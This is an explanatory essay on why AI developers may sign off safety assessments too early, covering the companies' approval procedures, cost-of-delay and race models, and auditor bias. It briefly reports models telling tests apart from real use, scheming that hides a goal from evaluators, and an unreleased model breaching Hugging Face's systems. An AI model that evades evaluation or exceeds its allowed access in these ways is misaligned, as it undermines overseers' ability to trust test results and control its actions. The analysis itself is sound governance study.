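# How Incentives Push AI Developers to Approve Safety Assessments Too Quickly

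## What is a safety sign-off, and who gives it?

A safety sign-off is the decision that lets an AI developer put a powerful new model to use. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing AI research with little supervision. After the tests, someone with the authority to sign off must still accept that the risk is low enough, and at all three companies that person works inside the company.

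Suppose a company plans to launch an AI model on Thursday. On Monday, its security specialists report that the model solved almost every hacking exercise they gave it, so the exercises no longer show the limits of its ability. Two of the specialists believe it still falls well short of a professional attacker. A third isn't sure and wants three more weeks to build harder exercises. Their report goes to the chief executive, who can either accept it and ship the model on Thursday or send it back and delay the launch.

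A *safety assessment* is the developer's overall judgement, with its evidence, of how dangerous a model is in a given use. *Sign-off* is the decision by an authorised person or body to accept that assessment and allow the use or release. A sign-off is *hasty* if it is given before the evidence supports it. By this definition, an executive can approve a model with limited capabilities in an afternoon without being hasty, and a hasty approval may turn out to do no harm.

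Developers try to make the question more manageable by setting *capability thresholds* in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. One way it can reach "Critical" is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems with no human help. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold is a *rule-out*. In the Thursday example, the specialists can no longer reach a rule-out from the exercises alone.

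Sometimes a developer can neither rule out that a model has reached a threshold nor confirm that it has, and must choose how to treat the model. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules. After more testing, it had concluded by 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold.

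Once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, it needs another argument, usually that the model has the ability but safeguards will keep it from doing serious damage. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case that covers use by a few trusted testers may not cover use by the public or *internal deployment*, which is use by the developer's own staff and systems, often before public release.

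The work before a launch produces a test result, a judgement and a decision, though people tend to call all of it "evaluation". A score of 90 per cent on a set of hacking exercises is a test result. Whether a model with that score could get into a hospital's network is a judgement, which depends on how realistic the exercises are and how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. The decision to launch depends on that judgement and on how much remaining risk the company is willing to accept, which no test measures. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook on catastrophic risk, listed a "capability decision" as a separate step after the assessments.

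### How Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. The signers had to decide which AI Safety Level (ASL) the model needed. Each level was a numbered package of safeguards tied to capability thresholds. Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place, and it would need ASL-4 if it could not rule out that the model had reached the next set of thresholds.

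Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report of about 200 pages on the model, describes the steps. Staff tested several snapshots of the model from different points in its training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so refusals could not hide an ability. Anthropic considered every snapshot's scores in its assessment, and for many of the dangerous abilities it used the highest-scoring snapshot as its measure.

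Three specialist teams made the first assessment. Two covered biology and cybersecurity. The third, the newly formed Takeoff Intel, was named after the idea of a "takeoff" in which AI speeds up its own development. The teams summarised their findings in a capability report, which a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel then issued a final version of the report, and the stress-testers commented on that too. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member accountable for carrying out the policy, were responsible for the decision and chose ASL-3.

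The call was close on autonomous AI research. Anthropic could rule out the ASL-4 threshold without much argument if a model stayed below fixed scores on a set of benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic therefore ruled out the threshold based mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, together with a survey of employees. It had partly prepared for this when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report, to the stricter standard, for every later frontier model that was more capable. That way, keeping to its policy would not depend on such difficult judgements. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, after the launch.

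Under this procedure, only the two signers could stop the release. The specialists supplied evidence and the stress-testers raised objections, but Anthropic doesn't describe either group as having a vote.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

The procedure changed within the month, when Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy on 24 February. Anthropic has amended the text several times since, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

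Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the same two people still decide, but they approve a Risk Report covering all the company's public models and some internal ones, instead of a safety level for each model. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each launch. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must also publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Subject experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it, though the list of steps does not name the stress-testing team or any other team.

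Anthropic also dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations alone. It will still delay in one case, when it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

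On paper, either signer can block a release by withholding approval. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterward. Both must approve beforehand only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers can comment but have no vote. A full outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and Anthropic has cut from the public version information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

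The policy has no rule for what happens if the two signers disagree, or if they are still undecided on the planned release date. The release should wait until both approve. But one of the signers runs the company, and a Responsible Scaling Officer who refused to approve would have no written right to take the dispute to the board before launch.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its limits

OpenAI's rule for disagreements favours the chief executive. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on a new model and submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or testing by an outside organisation. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how the company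 plans to contain the risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others.

This process produces a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". If members still want a deep dive when the launch date comes, the chief executive may wait for it or go ahead. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model past the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the chief executive also makes the final judgment on whether they do.

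The board sits above the chief executive and may reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Directors also have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). However, the framework does not require the board's consent for a release, so the board has to step in to stop one.

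These rules come from the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers back to them for the details of who decides. But on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was responding to Astra's test results and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises a broader approach but gives no new decision rules. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

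The fullest later description is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 rules, the group assessed every deployment within the framework's scope. The new wording leaves unclear whether the group's review is now optional, which would be a large change, or "may" is just loose drafting.

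### Google DeepMind's unnamed decider

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires staff to prepare a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not name the person who decides, but a separate update on AI responsibility (Google, 2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases.

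The forum can therefore block a release, but it is harder to establish who can overrule it. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph, in which Google DeepMind mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that section as "thin", which seems fair. Read literally, the rules favour delay when the forum can't agree, because it has not found the risk acceptable. Disputed cases presumably go to somebody more senior, but the framework does not identify that person or set a deadline for their answer.

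If the tests place a model below every threshold, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable and asks for no safety case. For models above a misuse threshold, it may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker protection. Anthropic sends that kind of argument to its board. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards on such grounds only if it publicly admits it, stays more protective than the rival and finds that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

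### Approval for use inside the company

Most of these procedures center on the public launch, but a model may become dangerous before then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing just before release misses several dangers. Before a model is released, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and, if it has unintended goals, it could sabotage research while working inside the company. METR wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

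The three companies have moved towards this unevenly. OpenAI's November rules require a review before internal use. Google DeepMind requires acceptance of the remaining risk before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model has reached a threshold for AI research or for evading oversight. For its misuse thresholds, which cover weapons and cyberattacks, it requires that acceptance only before external release. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or AI-research risks than any model it has publicly analysed. Its next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to use such a model still looks reasonable.

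## Why would a developer settle a safety question too early?

Under each of these procedures, someone has to decide when to stop testing. In the Thursday example, one specialist wanted three more weeks to build harder exercises. The company would immediately start losing sales and falling behind competitors, while the extra testing might catch a flaw that may not exist. If the company missed a real flaw, other people would suffer much of the harm. So the company can have sound commercial reasons to skip testing that everyone else would want it to do.

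### What another round of testing is worth

A short calculation shows how large this gap can be. Let *p* be the chance that the AI model has a serious flaw, and *v* the chance that another round of testing finds it. *H* is the harm if the testers miss it, and *s* is the share of that harm that the developer bears. *D* is the *cost of delay*, which covers lost revenue, lost competitive position and the benefits that users go without. On average, another round averts harm worth *p × v × H*. It pays for society if

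*p × v × H > D*

and for the developer only if

*p × v × H × s > D*.

In an invented example, a system has a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm if missed. Another round of testing would catch the flaw half the time, but the delay would cost the developer $50 million. The round is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million, to society, which is twice what it costs. A developer that bears 20 per cent of the harm gets only $20 million of that value, so it would lose $30 million by waiting. It would therefore launch without the extra round unless something other than money held it back. It would need to bear more than half of the harm for the round to more than pay for itself.

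Suppose the tests are weaker and *v* is only 10 per cent, which could happen because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The round is then worth $20 million even to society, which is less than the delay costs, so it isn't worth running. But the launch is no safer. A clean result from the weaker test would lower the chance of a flaw only from 2 per cent to about 1.8 per cent, whereas the stronger test would have halved it. The useful options are to build a better test or restrict the release. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

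This simple arithmetic assumes that a missed flaw always causes the harm, that engineers can fix a discovered flaw for free, and that the test never raises a false alarm. It also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million, though many people would pay extra to avoid the first. Finally, it assumes the signer knows *p*, but in practice *p* is a matter of opinion.

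The assumption most open to challenge is that *D* is the same for the developer and for society. Users lose benefits during a delay that don't appear in the company's accounts, which makes society's *D* larger. But a sale lost to a rival hurts the company and hardly anyone else, which makes society's *D* smaller. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes the case of a single firm with no rivals. The firm's timing matches society's if the ratio of harm it escapes paying for to harm it pays for equals the ratio of its users' gains to its own profit. In the example, the developer escapes $4 of harm for every $1 it pays. If users also gained $4 for every $1 of profit, a delay that cost the developer $50 million would cost society $250 million, and neither would want the extra round. A low *s* therefore doesn't prove that a developer is in too much of a hurry, because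 that also depends on who loses from the delay.

### Testing until something passes

The calculation so far concerns a single round. A developer that runs several rounds also chooses which result to stop on. *Optional stopping* means continuing to test after unwelcome results and stopping once a welcome one appears.

If a test wrongly passes an unsafe AI model 20 per cent of the time, three independent tries give a 49 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and ten tries give 89 per cent. If the tries share the same blind spots, the figure for three is between 20 and 49 per cent, because repeating a flawed test adds little chance of a different result. A team can get a wrong pass this way without falsifying anything, if it finds reasons to distrust each failure (the set-up was wrong, the grader was too harsh) and accepts the pass without question.

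The damage from retesting a model until it passes depends on which results the signer sees. Suppose a safe model passes the test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 20 per cent of the time. A single pass is 4.5 times as likely from a safe model, which is mildly reassuring. But two fails followed by a pass are about 14 times as likely from an unsafe model. A signer who sees only the last result should therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who sees all three.

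Statisticians disagree about how much the stopping rule matters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that repeating a test until it gives the desired result inflates false positives under conventional analysis. Bayesian decision theory, which updates a probability with each new result, can represent stopping more naturally, but a Bayesian analyst still needs the complete record. Retesting is proper after engineers have changed the model or repaired a broken test, but problems arise when developers investigate only the failures.

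A developer can also stop testing too soon because early results look safe. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 attempts will include no successes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes software for ending evaluations early to save money, treats this risk as most serious in tests for dangerous abilities. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, the software multiplies its measure of uncertainty by five before deciding whether to stop, so that testing runs longer and rare successes are more likely to appear.

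### How the party seeking approval chooses when to stop

Full disclosure would deal with the hidden failures, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to stop testing at a convenient moment. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) show why in *Research and the Approval Process*, which models approval mathematically, mainly with medicines in mind. An "informer", such as a drug company, pays for research and wants approval. An "evaluator", such as a regulator, grants or refuses it. The informer earns the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from a good product and loses from a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives and revise the same estimate of the chance that the product is good.

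An evaluator who has to decide on the spot will approve once the expected gain covers the expected loss. If the loss from a bad approval is nine times the gain from a good one, the evaluator approves when the estimated probability that approval is right reaches 90 per cent. Henry and Ottaviani first consider an informer who may ask for approval only once, at a time it chooses, and an evaluator who must then answer yes or no. The informer tests until the estimate reaches 90 per cent, then stops, because further research would cost money and could only hurt its chances of approval.

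Suppose research is free and half of all products are good. The evaluator eventually approves every good product, along with one bad product for every nine good ones, or about 56 per cent of all products. The informer hides nothing, and the evaluator makes no mistake given the evidence it has. Yet on average the evaluator is no better off than if it had refused everything, because the informer stops researching as soon as the evidence makes approval and refusal equally attractive to the evaluator.

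At AI developers, the person who evaluates the safety evidence works for the company that supplies it. A chief executive who signs off on a release shares in the gains from the launch and may bear only part of the harm. If the executive bears a fifth of the loss, a bad approval hurts them 1.8 times as much as a good one benefits them, so they need to be only about 64 per cent confident that the system is safe before approving it, rather than 90 per cent. The specialists can then stop testing much earlier and still get approval.

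Henry and Ottaviani compare two ways of giving the evaluator more power. An evaluator who can send the informer back for more evidence can require stronger evidence for approval, but the informer also gives up sooner on products that look doubtful, since approval is harder to get. An evaluator who can commit to a standard beforehand does better, and if research is free and delay harmless, this eliminates bad approvals. Capability thresholds are an attempt at something similar, though a company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. The results still hold if the informer sees the findings privately, provided that it can prove what it found and the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. For an AI signer, the second condition would mean knowing how many rounds the team ran before the one in the report.

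### How a rival's launch raises the price of waiting

Competition affects the calculation mainly through *D*. In a quiet month, the developer for whom another round is worth $20 million might face a delay cost of $15 million, so it runs the round. If a competitor then announces a launch for the following week, the cost of delay rises to $50 million, because customers who switch may not come back. The developer now ships, though nothing about the model's safety has changed. Most of the extra $35 million is business that would go to the competitor, so society's cost of delay has barely changed.

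*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), and its score is its ability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill mostly decides the race and taking fewer precautions helps little. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

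A team that trims its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, these effects balance at a precaution level of *μ* / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each take half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If *e* drops to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

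Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent once the teams learn their own abilities, and it is just as high if they learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. These percentages come from a model of a one-shot contest in which precautions always slow a team down and ability is a random draw, so they aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that more competitors and a greater fear of losing both shorten testing.

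Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it would, on average, leave them worse off. Each firm would prefer that nobody reached it under those conditions.

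Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares how much a low *s* and a high *D* each push developers to hurry. He considers three laboratories in a period when AI is speeding up its own development. Each gains by arriving first and bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. In his illustrative scenario, the period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule on research effort. He assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Removing the contest before the other pressure closes over nine-tenths of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share is 65 per cent when averaged over both orders of removing the two pressures, and 44 per cent if he assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead.

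That result depends partly on the speed Gan assumed. He supposed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, found that impatience and harm the laboratories would not bear could not explain so much haste, and set the strength of competition to account for the rest. The result still casts doubt on remedies that work only through *s*, since a developer made liable for more of the harm may still fear losing the market. It also implies a limit to what one cautious laboratory can achieve. When one of Gan's laboratories slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the rule bound everyone.

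*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice added to a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60, but they found no difference. People's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

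Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after the other player had just done so. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. That effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people treat harm to outsiders. But it suggests that increasing what people personally stand to lose from a bad outcome may deter risk-taking less than one would expect when they can see a rival taking risks.

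### How honest people come to approve too soon

Few executives would say they knew the risk and decided to run it, though the arithmetic can give that impression. Those who deny it needn't be lying. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) explain why accountants at respected firms approved the accounts of companies such as Enron, which collapsed in 2001. They blame "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressure that biases people's conclusions without their noticing. They think this unconscious bias is much more common than deliberate corruption.

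People with a stake in a conclusion tend to notice evidence that supports it and scrutinize contrary evidence more closely. Experiments on professional auditors, discussed in a later section, are consistent with this. In the cost-of-delay example, this bias can easily affect the estimate of *p*, the chance of a flaw, because no one can look it up. The extra round benefits society on balance if *p* is above 1 per cent. A signer who sincerely comes to believe that *p* is 0.5 per cent rather than 2 per cent will see no conflict between the launch and the public interest.

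According to Moore and colleagues, people are more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors judge accounts that the client has prepared, and an AI signer usually receives a report that colleagues have drafted. If the draft concludes that the model is below the threshold, the signer only has to find nothing badly wrong with it.

Small compromises can also escalate. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who approves a practice at the edge of the rules. A year later the client goes slightly past the edge, and to object, the auditor would have to explain the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth the auditor and client are covering up the violation together. An AI developer that releases models every few months could go through the early stages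 much faster. Once the developer has accepted staff impressions in place of a test for one model, it is awkward to call the same evidence inadequate for the next.

The timing of the penalties also favours approval. A refusal disappoints close colleagues and costs money immediately, while a wrong approval only risks disgrace later. Moore and colleagues argue that people tend to risk a larger loss to avoid a sure one. This argument is weaker for very unlikely disasters, because Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists they cite, also found that people often give small probabilities too much weight. A vivid 1 per cent chance of catastrophe might frighten the person signing off into waiting.

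Moore and colleagues doubt that the threat of lawsuits corrects the bias, because legal penalties are distant and uncertain while pressure from the client is immediate. A firm may have every reason to want honest audits even though the career of the partner in charge depends on keeping one client happy. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group to uphold its standards, but senior people in the firm overruled it on the Enron account. If this kind of bias is at work in AI companies, an investigator looking for a memo admitting that a model was unsafe will probably not find one, because nobody at the company believed the model was unsafe.

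### Why a developer might wait, or wait too long

A serious objection is that *s* could be much higher than 20 per cent, which was an invented figure. A developer whose model causes a disaster may face lawsuits and new regulation, and may lose the large customers who provide much of its revenue. These losses can exceed the direct harm. If a model leaks $100 million worth of confidential files and frightened clients then cancel $500 million of contracts, *s* is 5, and the developer has reason to test far more than society would ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the advantages of a reliable product can all change the outcome.

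This defence is strongest for moderate harms that people can trace to their source. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if a firm worth $200 billion contributes to a $1 trillion catastrophe, it can pay for at most 20 per cent of the damage, whatever the courts decide. So a developer could be overly cautious about leaked files but not cautious enough about biological weapons.

Some disasters, however, would ruin the developers along with everybody else. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two unregulated firms that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of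 the other. If it is high enough, racing makes sense for neither firm, and the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

Competition can even make firms wait too long to launch. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci also consider two firms with similar technology, where the first to launch learns whether it is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. If testing before release is poor, each firm may prefer to let the other launch first, and launches then come later than would be best for the two firms together. If testing is good and the first mover gains a lasting advantage, the firms race to launch.

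The person who signs may be more cautious than the company. A safety officer who approves a model that later kills people may lose their career, but gets little credit for approving one that launches on time and does no harm. The officer therefore has good reason to ask for one more round even when *v* is 10 per cent and the round is a waste. A chief executive has more to gain from the launch, so where both must sign, as at Anthropic, the executive may well lean towards approval and the officer towards delay.

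Delay can also harm people, though they are hard to identify. If the model would have helped doctors reach a diagnosis or security staff repair a weakness, a three-week delay allows harm that it could have prevented. Henry and Ottaviani show that an evaluator who ignores the benefits to the informer (the party doing the research and seeking approval), and doesn't pay for the research, sets too strict a standard once research is expensive or delay does enough harm. The informer then abandons good products that further study would have vindicated. Past a certain point, society does better to let the informer choose when to stop, even though some bad products will be approved. Whether AI testing has reached that point is disputable. Three weeks of exercises cost little compared with a clinical trial, but three weeks of delay may be expensive in a fast-moving market.

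### What each account predicts

One pause or rushed launch is weak evidence for or against any of these explanations, since each allows for both. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some internal work with Astra shows that a developer will sometimes delay its own work to guard against an uncertain harm. It doesn't show how often developers do this, or how OpenAI treats a risk that would fall mainly on outsiders.

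If the cost of delay drives decisions, a developer would study the same ambiguous result for several more weeks when no rival is close to launching, but for only a few more days when one is. It would run extra rounds of testing more often after bad results than after good ones, and its evidence at approval would barely meet the required standard. It would also be more careful about harms to its own customers than about harms to other people.

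If moral seduction were the cause, the people involved would sincerely believe that they had been careful. Their standards would slip in small steps, each easy to defend by pointing to the one before. Outsiders with no stake in the launch would find the same file less convincing. Heavier fines would change behaviour less than they would if developers were knowingly weighing the risk against the gain, because people who don't think they are taking a risk have no reason to fear the penalty.

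If concern about liability and reputation makes developers careful enough, they should test longer when the possible loss is larger, and a competitor's launch date should make little difference. They should also hold back models without outside pressure, and do so more often after an accident somewhere in the industry has reminded them of the risk. If the people who approve assessments are too timid, there should be a record of long delays for tests that were very unlikely to change anyone's mind, followed by releases that turned out to be harmless. Harmless releases are ambiguous evidence, though, because the delay may have given engineers time to fix problems.

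## Why is a safety assessment hard for its signer to check?

Whether another round of testing is worthwhile depends on *p*, the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the executive who signs the assessment has to rely on someone else's estimate of it. The executive can confirm that the specialists ran the tests they listed and copied down the scores correctly. It is much harder to confirm that they interpreted the scores correctly, and for some risks nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

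In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a popular plan to let AI agents do more and more of the research that makes the next generation of AI safe. They focus on *alignment*, or whether a model's aims match what its developers intend, and in particular on *scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They conclude that the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if no AI sabotages the work. The paper is an argument with examples, not an experiment, but much of it applies equally to assessments that people write.

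### What the tests stand in for

To measure scheming directly, a developer would have to give a model a real chance to do serious harm. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, staged scenarios, signals from inside the network, and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much a proxy reveals about the model's behaviour in real use.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to define one. Interpreting an alignment proxy is harder because human judgement about it is systematically flawed. People err in the same direction, so asking more of them doesn't cancel out the errors.

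Bowkis and colleagues use the historical example of the aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious consequences, but an over-optimistic safety assessment can put a misaligned model into use before anyone finds the mistake. However, the history of physics is weak evidence about how well AI researchers interpret their own tests, and Bowkis and colleagues report no measured error rate.

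Dangerous abilities are easier to measure than scheming, since a model that breaks into a system has shown that it can. But developers need proxies for these abilities too. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while getting past the companies that screen DNA orders. The automatic grader can pass designs that would not produce a working virus and fail some that might. Anthropic plans to retire the test. Human grading can be inconclusive too. Of three chemistry experts who tried the model, two found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero out of four.

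### How error and incentive combine

The paper is about error, and its argument does not involve commercial incentives. Its researchers could get the answer wrong even with unlimited time and no stake in the launch date. At a company with a launch date, however, incentives can affect which errors go uncorrected.

A file of 20 test results might contain four errors, two that make the model look safer than it is and two that make it look more dangerous. The team rechecks only the alarming results, because those are holding up the launch, and correctly fixes the two faulty ones. The file now has two errors instead of four, but both favour approval. Nobody has been dishonest, and a signer who audited the corrections would find them justified.

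Fuzzy evidence also leaves more room for the moral seduction that Moore and colleagues described in auditors. A mathematician can correct a signer who hopes that an invalid proof is valid, but when a signer hopes that a staged scenario resembles real use, respectable experts may disagree about whether it does.

### Ten results that share one assumption

Even if every result is correct, the signer still has to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. They give no numbers, but a worked example shows how much the shared assumption can matter.

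In a simple example, a model has an initial 20 per cent chance of scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. An honest model would always pass each of ten tests, and a scheming model would pass each one half the time, so every pass halves the odds of scheming. If the tests are independent, ten passes divide the odds by 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten tests assume that the model cannot tell them from real use, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes everything. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then

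0.9 × (1 / 1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

The ten passes now divide the odds of scheming by about 10 instead of 1,024. This leaves the chance near 2.5 per cent, roughly a hundred times the first answer, even though the ten scores are the same.

Another ten tests of the same kind would lower the chance of scheming only from 2.46 to 2.44 per cent. Studying the assumption would be far more useful. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.27 per cent.

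This difference could determine whether the model launches. In the earlier example of a $10 billion harm and a $50 million delay, another round benefited society if the chance of a flaw was above 1 per cent. A signer who treats the ten results as independent would put the chance below that and ship the model. One who notices the shared assumption would put it above 1 per cent and wait, provided the next round could avoid that assumption.

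In practice, the signer has no list of the assumptions that the studies share. Some are easy to spot, as when two studies use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to remain unknown. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time. Banks had a similar problem before 2008, when analysts used data from years of rising house prices to estimate how mortgages would default together. A developer can simplify the task by relying on a few key studies, but then the signer has to trust whoever chose them.

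Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. They concern the company's experience with earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training, the training that these models received, and its alignment assessment. These four arguments provide better support than four versions of one test, but the first and last would both weaken if earlier models had also behaved well partly because they recognised tests.

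### Tests that a model has outgrown

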